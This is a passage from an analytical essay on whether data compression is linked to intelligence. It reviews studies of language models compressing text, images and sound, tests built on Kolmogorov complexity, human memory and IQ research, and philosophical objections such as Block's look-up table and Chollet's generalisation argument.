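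These figures leave out Chinchilla's weights. If the weights are counted, PNG and FLAC compress far better than Chinchilla, as gzip did on Wikipedia. The result is still interesting as a measure of what the model can predict. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, but it could pick up regularities in an image or a recording from the bytes it had just read. It probably didn't need to recognise the content to do this, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness and sound waves change gradually. Small transformers that Delétang and colleagues trained only on text could not do this, and their compressed images and sound were larger than the originals.

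In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), David Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues tested whether a small model could compress data better than standard compressors if its weights counted towards the compressed size. They trained transformers with millions rather than billions of parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these, and then compressed a gigabyte of new data of each kind. Even with the weights counted, the best models beat gzip and specialised formats. For example, they compressed sound to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC.

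This shows that predictive compression doesn't depend on language, since a network can learn it from raw sound. But models this small did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. One trained on text and images, for example, was generally poor at compressing sound. Later work has mostly aimed to compress each medium well. *Lossless data compression by large models* (2025), by Ziguang Li and colleagues, reports compressed files roughly half the size of FLAC's for sound and JPEG-XL's for images, using large models suited to each kind of data and not counting the size of the models.

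### Training on cellular automata and random programs

If compression teaches general skills, learning to predict data that has no human meaning should help with later tasks. Cellular automata are a convenient source of such data. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Some lead to a blank or repeating row, some to apparent noise, and a few to intricate patterns that are neither.

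In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained a separate language-model network on each of a range of cellular automaton rules, then tested the networks on reasoning puzzles and on predicting chess moves. Networks trained on rules with complex behaviour did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive rules, and often better than those trained on chaotic ones. The compression view explains this well. A network has almost nothing to learn from a blank row and can find no regularities in noise, but a complex pattern has structure that it can find through a long search.

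In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the outputs of random programs, hoping to bring the networks closer to Solomonoff induction. They got better at predicting several other kinds of sequence.

More recent experiments train a model on artificial data before training it on language. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), by Dan Lee and colleagues, used automata whose rules are small neural networks. Training first on 164 million tokens of their output improved a model's later language modelling by up to 6% and let it reach the same level up to 1.6 times as fast. This worked better than training first on ten times as much ordinary text, and the gains carried over to tests of mathematics and coding. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues found a similar effect with strings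 of nested brackets. A model with a billion parameters, trained first on these strings, reached the same loss on natural language with about a third less training data.

This is good evidence that part of what helps a model learn language doesn't come from language. Cellular automata have no vocabulary, and nobody has divided their world into objects and intentions, so the model can't have learned human concepts from them. It has probably learned something more basic, such as how to work out the current rule from earlier tokens and apply it to later ones. The warm-up helped the models learn faster from human abstractions, but they still had to train on a great deal of text before they could solve math problems.

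### Asking for the program itself

Code length shows how well a model predicts a sequence, but not whether it has found the process that generated it. Some tests therefore require models to produce that process. In *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), Ori Yoran and colleagues gave models a sequence and asked them to write the shortest program that prints it. Some sequences were real data, including text, DNA and sound, and others were the outputs of programs that the researchers had generated. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, two leading models of 2024, did poorly on both the real and the generated sequences. Smaller models that Yoran and colleagues trained for the task compressed the generated sequences better than earlier methods, but improved little on real data.

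*SuperARC* has a similar aim but uses much shorter sequences. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, asked language models for a formula that reproduces each of 100 short strings of 0s and 1s. They sorted the correct answers into three groups: plain copies of the string, lists of the positions where a 1 occurs, and everything else, which they took to reflect some insight into the pattern. The score is

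φ = c₁ · r₁ + c₂ · r₂/10 + c₃ · r₃/100,

where r₁ is the share of answers that show insight, r₂ the share that list positions and r₃ the share that copy the string. Each c is between 0 and 1 and measures how simple the formulas are compared with the strings.

| System | Typical answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | Short program | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | List of positions | 0.042 |
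| An earlier Gemini model | Copy of the string | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | Incorrect | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models can improve on ordinary tests while getting worse at finding the rules behind data. The scores are weak evidence for this. GPT-4.5 leads the language models only because the scoring formula favours lists over copies. Its c₂ is 0.42, whereas an exact copy gets 0.76, so by the test's measure its answers were more complex than the strings they described. It is also hard to believe that GPT-5.2 could not reproduce a single short string, when a copy would have counted as correct. The newer models probably attempted real formulas and got them wrong, or gave answers in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

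The perfect score at the top also means little. The researchers' method looks up short programs in a table that they computed in advance, and the test uses the same method to decide how complex each string is. According to the paper, the method "would achieve" perfect scores by design. For such short strings, Kolmogorov complexity also depends heavily on the choice of computer, so an equally reasonable one could favour other answers.

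The language models did much better when the test included sequences of whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memory, since many well-known sequences appear in training text with their formulas. They therefore prefer to test with 0s and 1s, which is a reasonable precaution against leaked answers but also removes the sequences for which a short rule would be most useful.

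A simpler part of the study avoids some of these problems. Models built to forecast time series had to predict the last digit of strings generated by a short recursive rule. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. All three had learned to predict large amounts of data, but this did not enable two of them to find simple rules of a new kind.

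### How much of the language objection remains?

The version about repeated strings doesn't apply to CompressARC. Its compressed description of the puzzle with the boxes was a table of colours and directions, which gzip could not have found by matching strings. So compression can find a rule as well as shared vocabulary, but only with a network that people designed to express such rules.

The version about a shared medium is also much weaker now. If language models did well on tests only because the tests are in writing, they should fail at coloured grids and unexplained games. Most of them do receive the grids as rows of characters, but they can't work out the hidden rule from skill with English prose.

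The claim about inherited abstractions has stronger support. Every system in this area that reasons well across very different tasks has learned from text, and those that haven't either depend on human design or do one kind of task. The evidence can't yet show whether text matters because of the human concepts in it or because of its volume and variety. Hu's vision model had only a small collection of puzzles to learn from, while o3 had much of the internet. A fair comparison would need data without words that is as large and varied as the text. Random programs could supply it in any quantity, but so far researchers have used them only in small experiments.

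## Is compression tied to intelligence in people?

People are the clearest example of general intelligence, so if intelligence requires compression, people should compress what they see and hear. If intelligence and compression are also correlated, people who compress better should do better on intelligence tests. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with letter puzzles and memory tasks.

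### The C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado built an intelligence test on the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. In their C-test (the C stands for comprehension), each question is a series of letters to continue, as in many IQ tests. A computer generated the series and graded them by Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give three examples:

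| Difficulty (Kt) | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The middle series interleaves two simpler ones. One runs backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e). A program that generates it needs both rules, whereas the first series needs only one, to move forward three letters.

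These puzzles often have more than one defensible answer, so the designers kept a series only if all the shortest programs that fit it agreed on the next letter. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this requirement. The next letter is c if the rule is one a, two bs, three cs and so on, but d if every letter after a appears twice. The two rules are about equally long, so neither answer is clearly right.

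People who took the C-test solved fewer series as the difficulty rose, and those who did well also tended to do well on a conventional IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, calls these results preliminary. He also reports that people solved very few series of difficulty 8 or higher. But almost any adult can solve the example rated 9, so the two sets of ratings probably use different scales.

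The link with difficulty is the more interesting result. Test designers usually find out how hard a question is by counting how many people get it wrong. A computer calculated the C-test's difficulty ratings without data about people, yet the ratings predicted which questions people would find hard. The correlation with IQ is less surprising, since IQ tests often contain letter series too.

A person's knowledge also affects which descriptions are short. Anyone who knows the kings and queens of England can easily continue the series William I, William II, Henry I, but the original C-test measured programs in a minimal language that contained no such knowledge. Hernández-Orallo's 2026 version uses a language model as the reference computer, so "the kings and queens of England" counts as a short program. When twelve language models took this test, their performance fell as difficulty rose (rank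 correlation −0.79).

### A simple program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of 100. The program looked for keywords such as "number" and "sequence" to identify the type of question, then applied a fixed rule for that type. For number series, it tried a few common patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. For some word puzzles, it searched a word list until something fitted.

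The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist H. J. Eysenck, but only 59, 60 and 84 on three others. Sanghi and Dowe attribute the low scores to questions that depend on general knowledge and language. They also gave the program a lot of help. They rewrote most of the questions by hand, and when they couldn't present a question to it, as with pictures, they gave it the score expected from guessing.

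The program used regularities that its programmers had found. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, trace the program to the realisation that most IQ questions come in a few formats. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) points out that a program with knowledge of only the most common kinds of series can continue aaaaaaa but not aacaeag, and will still earn a fair score if those kinds make up much of the test.

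An IQ score is therefore much better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. A person who continues number series well can usually do many other things well, but this program could only answer a few types of test question. So the C-test's correlation with IQ is evidence only about people. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also concluded that the C-test measures at most a part of intelligence.

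Sanghi and Dowe still consider compression important. They cite a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that a machine should pass the Turing test and also have a compressed representation of the subject. The second requirement would exclude a giant table of stored answers. But a similar requirement for IQ tests would not exclude Sanghi and Dowe's own program, because it is only 960 lines long.

### How people remember sequences

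Working memory holds information, such as a phone number, for a few seconds. Most people can keep only about four to seven unrelated items in it, but they can remember more by grouping items into chunks. Psychologists increasingly treat this as compression. According to *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Mathy and Feldman found that people remember lists of digits better if the lists contain rising or falling runs, such as 3456. Brady and colleagues showed people circles made of two coloured rings and found that they remembered colours better when those colours had often appeared together.

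These experiments show that regularity helps, but not what kind of description people store. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) tests one proposal, a small formal language for sequences of two items, A and B. Its instructions are to stay on the same item, switch to the other one, or repeat something a given number of times, and repetitions can contain other repetitions. The complexity of a sequence is the length of its shortest description in this language, so AAABBBAAABBB is no more complex than AAABBB, though it is twice as long.

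In the main task, people heard a repeating sequence of high and low tones and had to notice when one tone was wrong. For ten sequences of 16 tones, complexity correlated at 0.98 with a combined measure of slowness and errors, and at 0.94 with people's ratings of how complex the sequences were. At the highest complexity, people caught only 41% of the wrong tones.

A wrong tone can also stand out simply because it creates an unusual transition, such as two As in a row in a sequence that nearly always alternates. Planton and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of complexity after allowing for this kind of surprise:

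| Tones in the sequence | Number of sequences | Worse performance per unit of complexity (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| 8 | 35 | 10.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 24.2 |
| 16 | 10 | 52.2 |

This pattern is good evidence for compression. Six tones fit into working memory as they are, but 16 do not, so there is little need to compress the shorter sequences. The effect also appeared when people watched sequences, so it is not specific to hearing. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* (Al Roumi, Planton and colleagues, 2023) adds further support.

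However, people don't seem to find the shortest description. In the formal language, the shortest description of ABBAAB is three pairs, AB, BA and AB, but this splits up the double B and the double A. Planton and colleagues got a better fit to the data from 113 people by allowing only descriptions that keep such runs together. This makes sense because a sequence of 16 tones can have tens of thousands of descriptions, too many to search while listening. But they made this change after seeing the results of one experiment, and they included that experiment in the data used to test it, so the improvement needs confirmation on new sequences.

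Both versions of the formal language predicted performance better than six older measures of complexity, including Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the new strings in a sequence and comes from the same family of algorithms as gzip. So people compress sequences, apparently by finding nested rules and not just matching strings as gzip does.

### Do better compressors reason better?

Planton and colleagues compared sequences, averaging over the people who heard them. Connecting compression with intelligence also requires comparing people. Chekaf, Gauvrit and colleagues (2018) compared people's fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge, in *Compression in Working Memory and Its Relationship With Fluid Intelligence*. Psychologists already knew that people with a larger working memory tend to have higher fluid intelligence. Chekaf and colleagues found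 that the estimated compressibility of the material predicted how well people remembered it, and that people's ability to compress information predicted their fluid intelligence well.

They concluded that compression explains the link between working memory and intelligence, and even that compression and intelligence are "equivalent problems". The first conclusion is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it. Many psychologists attribute the link to attention instead. Someone who is good at ignoring distractions will probably notice more patterns in a sequence and also solve more reasoning puzzles. The second conclusion is much too strong, because two abilities can be correlated without being the same.

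*Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* offers another explanation, that fluid intelligence depends on splitting a complex problem into simple parts and attending to each separately. To test this, the researchers redesigned standard reasoning puzzles to need little working memory or speed. Their explanation competes with Chekaf and colleagues' account of memory, but it challenges the compression claim in general less, because people often find a short description of a pattern by dividing it into simple parts.

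*Developmental Abilities to Form Chunks in Immediate Memory* tested children with a version of the electronic game Simon, in which players repeat a growing sequence of coloured lights, and graded the sequences by algorithmic complexity. Children's ability to form chunks was unrelated to the growth of their memory span. Compression may therefore help explain why some sequences are easier than others without explaining why older children remember more.

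*Organization in Working Memory is Driven by the Compressibility of Information* attributes some memory errors to lossy compression, which leaves room for other items. Errors and response times depended on how compressible the material was.

### Simplicity as a principle of cognition

Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many patterns, so the mind needs some way to choose among them. In 2003, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi, a co-inventor of clustering by compression, proposed that the mind prefers the pattern that gives the shortest description of the data, and that the same principle applies to perception, learning and reasoning.

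Suppose a book covers the middle of a pencil, leaving only the ends visible. People see one pencil, not two short pieces that happen to line up. One pencil also has a shorter description, because it needs one position and one direction, while two pieces need two of each. A preference for shorter descriptions would explain why people continue a, d, g, j with m, although countless other rules fit those four letters.

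An older theory holds that people choose the most probable explanation. The two theories are hard to tell apart because a good code gives short descriptions to probable things. One unbroken pencil, for example, is both simpler to describe and far more likely than two perfectly aligned pieces. This overlap helps if the aim is to unify theories of the mind, but it makes the principle hard to test. As with the Occam theorem, a researcher has to choose the language before looking at the data. Planton and colleagues largely did this by adapting a language they had developed earlier for sequences of positions on an octagon, so their results are better evidence for the principle than examples such as the pencil.

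### Are human categories badly compressed?

A word such as "bird" is a lossy description that covers thousands of species. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether people and language models make the same trade-off between compact categories and detail. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

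Each of the more than 40 models tested represents a word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in space. A standard method called k-means grouped words whose positions were close together. The groups resembled the human categories, with an average agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But within a category, a word's closeness to the category's name was only weakly related to how typical people rated it, with a correlation below 0.2 for most models.

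Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories by

L = I(X;C) + β · D,

where lower is better. I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is, so a few large categories score better than many small ones. D is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their category, and β, which sets the balance between the two, was 1. The human categories had higher scores than the models' groups in every comparison. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful for flexible reasoning.

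To see why the comparison favours the models, suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 5 and the salmon at 6.

| Grouping | I(X;C) | D | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow and penguin; salmon | 0.81 | 3.50 | 4.31 |
| Robin and sparrow; penguin and salmon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The biologically correct grouping gets a much worse score because this model puts the penguin near the salmon. K-means searches for the groups with the smallest D in the model's own space, and D is one of the two parts of L. People didn't choose their categories to suit that space, so the method almost guarantees that human categories get a higher L. The higher L therefore doesn't show that people compress badly. A fairer test would measure the distances with people's own judgements of similarity.

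L also seems to measure something different from code length. Among 13 models, it had no significant correlation with scores on the MMLU exam questions (r = −0.20, p = 0.51), and the model with the worst L had the best MMLU score. Shani and colleagues take this as evidence that efficient compression does not predict ability. But bits per character predict test scores very well, which suggests that L does not measure the relevant kind of compression. Thirteen models are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

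Shani and colleagues adapted their measure from a theory called the information bottleneck, in which a category's value depends on how much it reveals about something that matters, such as whether an animal lays eggs. Their data had no such target, so they used closeness in the model's space instead. With a suitable target, classing penguins as birds can be efficient, because "bird" conveys that they have feathers and lay eggs. Shani and colleagues cite work by Noga Zaslavsky and others that applies the original theory to human categories of animals and to colour names, which, as noted earlier, are close to optimal.

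People's preference for richer categories therefore counts against one measure of compression, but not against the view that people compress. It is a problem for the stronger view that intelligence is nothing more than compression, because the best grouping depends on its purpose, as with the translated novels. For example, a cook and a zoologist need to group the same animals differently.

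## Can compression and intelligence come apart?

A stupid system that compresses very well would count against the claim that good enough compression always brings intelligence, and an intelligent system that doesn't compress would count against the claim that intelligence requires compression. Philosophers have mostly tested these claims with imaginary machines, but language models now provide real cases.

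### Shorthand and Kepler's laws

Gzip is the obvious example of compression without intelligence, since it can shrink an astronomy book without any information about planets. *Why We Care About Understanding* replies that even gzip responds to real structure. It exploits repeated strings and frequent symbols, which amount to crude predictions of what comes next, but these are patterns in the text rather than in the planets it describes.

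The paper illustrates this with the records of Tycho Brahe, a 16th-century astronomer who logged the positions of the planets for two decades. A stenographer could copy the records in shorthand. Johannes Kepler instead found three laws that give a planet's position from a few numbers describing its orbit. Both methods compress the records, but shorthand helps only with other texts in the same notation, whereas Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next month.

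The amount of compression doesn't always reveal the deeper understanding, because it also depends on what else is in the records. Suppose each entry has 40 bits for a planet's position and 400 bits of remarks about the weather. Kepler's laws might cut the position to 5 bits, saving 35, while the stenographer's shorthand halves the remarks, saving 200. The stenographer compresses the records far more but can't predict anything about the planets. An ideal compressor would need both methods, so the example doesn't refute the claim that ideal compression is sufficient for intelligence. But it shows why one real compressor can beat another without understanding the subject better, and perhaps why stronger compressors sometimes classify texts worse.

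*Why We Care About Understanding* concludes that compression is only the "representational shadow" of understanding. To understand something is to have a mental model of its structure, and a good model makes compression possible. The paper also considers understanding that nobody can put into rules, such as a chess grandmaster's feel for a position. The grandmaster can't have stored every position, so the ability to judge new ones is a sign of compression too. This is a good argument for the necessity reading, as long as that reading doesn't require people to be able to state the compressed model.

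### Block's machine

Blockhead, the giant look-up table mentioned earlier, is named after the philosopher Ned Block, who described it in 1981. Its programmers have written down a sensible reply to everything a judge could say in a Turing test of fixed length. Most people agree that it isn't intelligent. The compression view's explanation is that it has memorised its answers instead of compressing them.

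A limit on size rules Blockhead out. A judge who types 2,500 characters, at about one bit of information per character, could plausibly type roughly 2^2,500, or 10⁷⁵², different things. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so any machine that could exist must generate its replies from a much shorter description.

*Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) claims that a measure of intelligence based on compression also overcomes John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book without understanding Chinese. This claim is less convincing, because Searle's rule book could be compact. A size limit excludes stored answers but doesn't settle whether following short rules amounts to understanding.

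*Compression Presupposes Its Object*, an essay written with help from AI and posted to the forum LessWrong, tries to use Block's example against the compression view. It imagines replacing the table with a short program that gives exactly the same replies. The essay argues that the program is no more intelligent than the table, since both carry out a fixed policy and neither searches for anything, so Blockhead's lack of intelligence can't be due to a lack of compression.

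This objection relies on an intuition that people may not share. A short program that answers 10⁷⁵² possible inputs sensibly has to work the answers out somehow, so its lack of intelligence is no longer obvious. The objection is stronger if intelligence means efficiency at acquiring new skills, because a fixed program acquires none, however short it is. The credit for its answers then belongs to whoever found the program.

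The essay also argues that a problem solver needs relevant knowledge, which doesn't have to be compact. For example, an inventor looking for a lamp filament can rule out most materials with a bulky, repetitive table of their properties. Intelligence therefore doesn't need the shortest description. But the table still has to cover materials the inventor hasn't tried in a lamp, so it must be shorter than a list of every possible experiment and its result.

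### Post-training makes models worse compressors

Post-training usually makes a language model better at solving problems and worse at predicting ordinary text, which is why Huang and colleagues tested only base models. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) measured the effect with a score that compares the bits a model saves with the computation it uses. The base version of Seed-OSS-36B scored 0.176, and the post-trained version scored 0.160.

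Both versions do the same amount of computation per token, so the difference comes from code length. By the paper's formula, code length rises from about 2.6 to 3.2 bits per token after post-training, an increase of 22%. Llama 3.2, a base model with three billion parameters, needs about 3.1 bits per token, and its tokens cover nearly the same amount of text. The post-trained Seed-OSS is therefore a slightly worse compressor than a model a twelfth of its size, although it is surely much better at solving problems.

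Pretraining and post-training have different goals. A base model learns to minimise code length, so it has to allow for everything people might write. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common form of post-training in which people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores determine how the first model's weights change. This rewards good answers but doesn't directly reward accurate probabilities for other text.

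For example, the answer, another question or an advertisement may follow a quiz question on a web page. A base model might give another question a probability of 1/4, so encoding that outcome would take two bits. A model trained to answer questions might give it 1/1,024, so encoding it would take ten.

Some of the damage may therefore be overconfidence rather than lost knowledge. Yuan and colleagues made a base model, Qwen3-8B, overconfident by sharpening its probabilities with a fixed formula that left the order of its guesses unchanged. Its code length rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token. But post-training can also reduce real abilities. *Large Language Models* cites an early experiment in which post-training lowered scores on some public language tests.

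A model can also get better at predicting text while getting worse at mathematics. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on shortening the token sequences that models process, reports an experiment with extra training on raw text before the instruction training. The model then predicted Wikipedia better, but its score on mathematics word problems fell from 67.8% to between 60.9% and 64.1%, depending on the set-up. These were single runs of one model, and the two abilities don't always conflict, since longer instruction training improved both in another of the paper's experiments.

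Conklin and colleagues found a similar limit with their measure of compression inside the model. A model's compression of web text predicted its scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not how well it followed instructions, such as writing an answer of a set length. Models that held more information about people's preferences tended to follow instructions better.

Defenders can reply that ordinary web text is the wrong data for testing a post-trained model, which should be better at compressing good answers to questions. Yuan and colleagues also note that a base model's loss still reliably predicts how well it will perform after post-training. Both points are reasonable, and the second suggests that compression is an important stage in building the model's abilities. But they mean that code length on ordinary text can't measure the finished model's intelligence.

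### Thinking for longer

A system can also solve more problems with no change to its weights, and so no change to its code length for text. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. The model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning. Even AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor.

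A stronger model's extra ability may take very few bits to convey. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) let a small model ask a stronger one up to ten yes-or-no questions about a problem and then revise its answer. Ten answers can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, but they closed 23–72% of the gap between the models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. The bits that decide whether a solution is right hardly affect its total code length, as with the one-digit answer at the end of a page of mathematics.

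### Measuring a whole agent in bits

*Agentic System as Compressor* proposes to measure a model together with its tools, documents and search by the number of bits it still needs to reach a solution. A sender knows the solution, and the receiver has the whole system:

1. The sender looks for a short message with which the system will produce the solution. For some tasks an equivalent solution is enough, such as any protein that passes the same checks.
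2. If many outputs would be acceptable, the sender tries a series of numbered random seeds, each of which makes the system produce a particular output, and sends the number of one that works. With 32 seeds this takes five bits.
3. If no seed works, the sender spells out the solution by arithmetic coding. One extra bit tells the receiver which method to use.

The value of a tool is the average number of bits it saves.

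| Task | What was added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed English text, per byte | A tool that reverses each line | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Chess games, per move | A list of legal moves | 9.83 | 6.55 |
| Answers to questions | Relevant documents | 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Functional proteins | Feedback from a checker | 403 | 28 |
| Short stories | A search through 64 summaries instead of one | 292 | 128 |

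Measuring in bits can reveal progress that a success rate doesn't show. If a change raises the chance of a correct solution from 2^(−100) to 2^(−10), the system still fails almost every time, but it needs 90 fewer bits. In the story experiment, returns also diminished as search grew. Going from one summary to eight saved 117 bits, and going from eight to 64 saved only another 48.

The proposal answers the objection about search by including search in the measurement, but it also makes "compression" cover almost any kind of help. The tools add nothing to the bit count, so Block's machine, with its giant table of answers, would get an excellent score. Nobody would call a model much more intelligent because it can reverse a line of text. In the protein result, the drop from 403 to 28 bits mostly restates a rise in the success rate from 68% to 98%, because nearly all the bits come from failures,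 which add over 1,000 bits each. The experiments were small, and the paper presents them as exploratory. For now, the method is better suited to comparing the parts of one system than to ranking different systems by intelligence.

### Trivia and limited computing time

Most of the information in ordinary data has little to do with anything worth understanding. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 99% of the information in a large set of small images is random to the models they trained, mainly the exact values of pixels. Text has more structure, but structure is still a tiny share of the information in it. A model could therefore reach a lower loss by getting better at predicting trivial details.

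The objection is weaker for details that no model can predict, such as a random serial number, because they add about the same number of bits to every good model's total and so don't change the ranking. Facts that a model can memorise are a bigger problem. The looped models described earlier reasoned better than ordinary models with the same loss, so the total doesn't fully measure reasoning ability, even if knowledge helps with reasoning too, as defenders can argue.

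Finzi and colleagues try to separate structure from randomness with a quantity they call epiplexity. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

This is the two-part code of MDL with a time limit. Epiplexity is the length of the chosen program, |P|, and randomness is the expected length of the remaining code. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the regret of an online code, which is the number of extra bits it uses while the model is still learning.

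The time limit matters because it changes what counts as structure. A secure random number generator is a short program, so its output has low Kolmogorov complexity. But if such generators exist, as cryptographers generally assume, no fast program can predict the output without the secret key. To any realistic observer, the output is almost purely random and has hardly any structure to learn.

A limit on computing time can also force a learner to find more structure than the data's source contains. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a cellular automaton many steps ahead. A network with a lot of computing time could apply the automaton's simple rule repeatedly, but one with less had to learn about the patterns that move across the grid and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. By this account, people need rich concepts partly because they can't simulate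 the world atom by atom.

In their chess experiment, the model that compressed its data less well learned more that it could reuse. One model learned from games written as a list of moves followed by the final position. The other got the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. This second task is harder, and the second model had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, it solved chess puzzles about as well as the first model and was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

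This counts against total code length as a measure of intelligence, but hardly against compression in general, since epiplexity is part of a shortest description. Defenders can accept epiplexity as a refinement and consider the length of the model as well as the total. But epiplexity doesn't measure intelligence either. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to that task.

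### What the best summary leaves out

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, objects that the simplest program that fits the past may prepare a system poorly for the future. Someone who drives to work by the main road every day could summarise a year of journeys as "take the main road". That summary omits the side streets, which the driver needs to know when the main road closes. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that an intelligent system has to allow for this kind of uncertainty.

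Chollet expresses how far a task goes beyond its training as a ratio, the generalisation difficulty:

GD = K(S|R) / K(S).

R is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and S is the shortest program that does well enough in the later test. If S is 400 bits long, and 300 of those bits are still needed when R is available, the difficulty is 300/400, or 0.75. If R already solves the test, the difficulty is close to zero. Chollet argues that a system that finds R and nothing else can do well on the test only when the difficulty is zero.

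*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) points out a technical weakness in the formula. The choice of programming language can change the ratio greatly, because the constant it adds to a code length can matter in a fraction even though it is harmless in a sum.

The best reply to the objection is that compression doesn't have to mean keeping one short summary. A lossless archive of the driver's year would keep any side street that appeared in the records. Solomonoff induction also keeps every program that fits the data, including those whose later predictions differ, so it can switch when circumstances change. This answers Chollet in theory, but a real system has limited memory and has to discard something. It can't work out from past data alone which details a new task will require. It also needs some idea of what it may have to do, so here too goals matter as well as compression.

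### Where do new concepts come from?

The remaining objection is that intelligent people invent concepts, whereas a compressor can only shorten what it is given. *AGI as Second Being* uses scientific revolutions as examples, and *Compression Presupposes Its Object* adds a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. Asked to add the numbers from 1 to 100, Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gave him 50 pairs that each sum to 101, or 5,050 in total. The essay accepts that this calculation is shorter, but says that Gauss had to supply the idea of pairing because it was not in the question.

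Gauss found a symmetry that was already in the numbers, and a good compressor has to find such regularities, so the example is a weaker objection than it looks. More generally, Solomonoff's set of all programs already contains every concept that a computer can express. Inventing a concept there means finding a program that nobody has tried before, and if the program shortens the total description, that is a reason to keep it.

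In *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI* (2013), Solomonoff also argues that one discovery can lead to another, because it is easier to find higher-order laws from a few laws that compress the data than from the data itself. For example, Kepler's three laws gave Newton a far better starting point for a theory of gravity than Brahe's tables would have.

This explains why compression helps with invention, but not how to find the new program among an enormous number of useless ones. CompressARC, for example, never produced the operations its designers had left out. A system can use compression to judge which of two ideas is better, but it also needs a way to come up with ideas.
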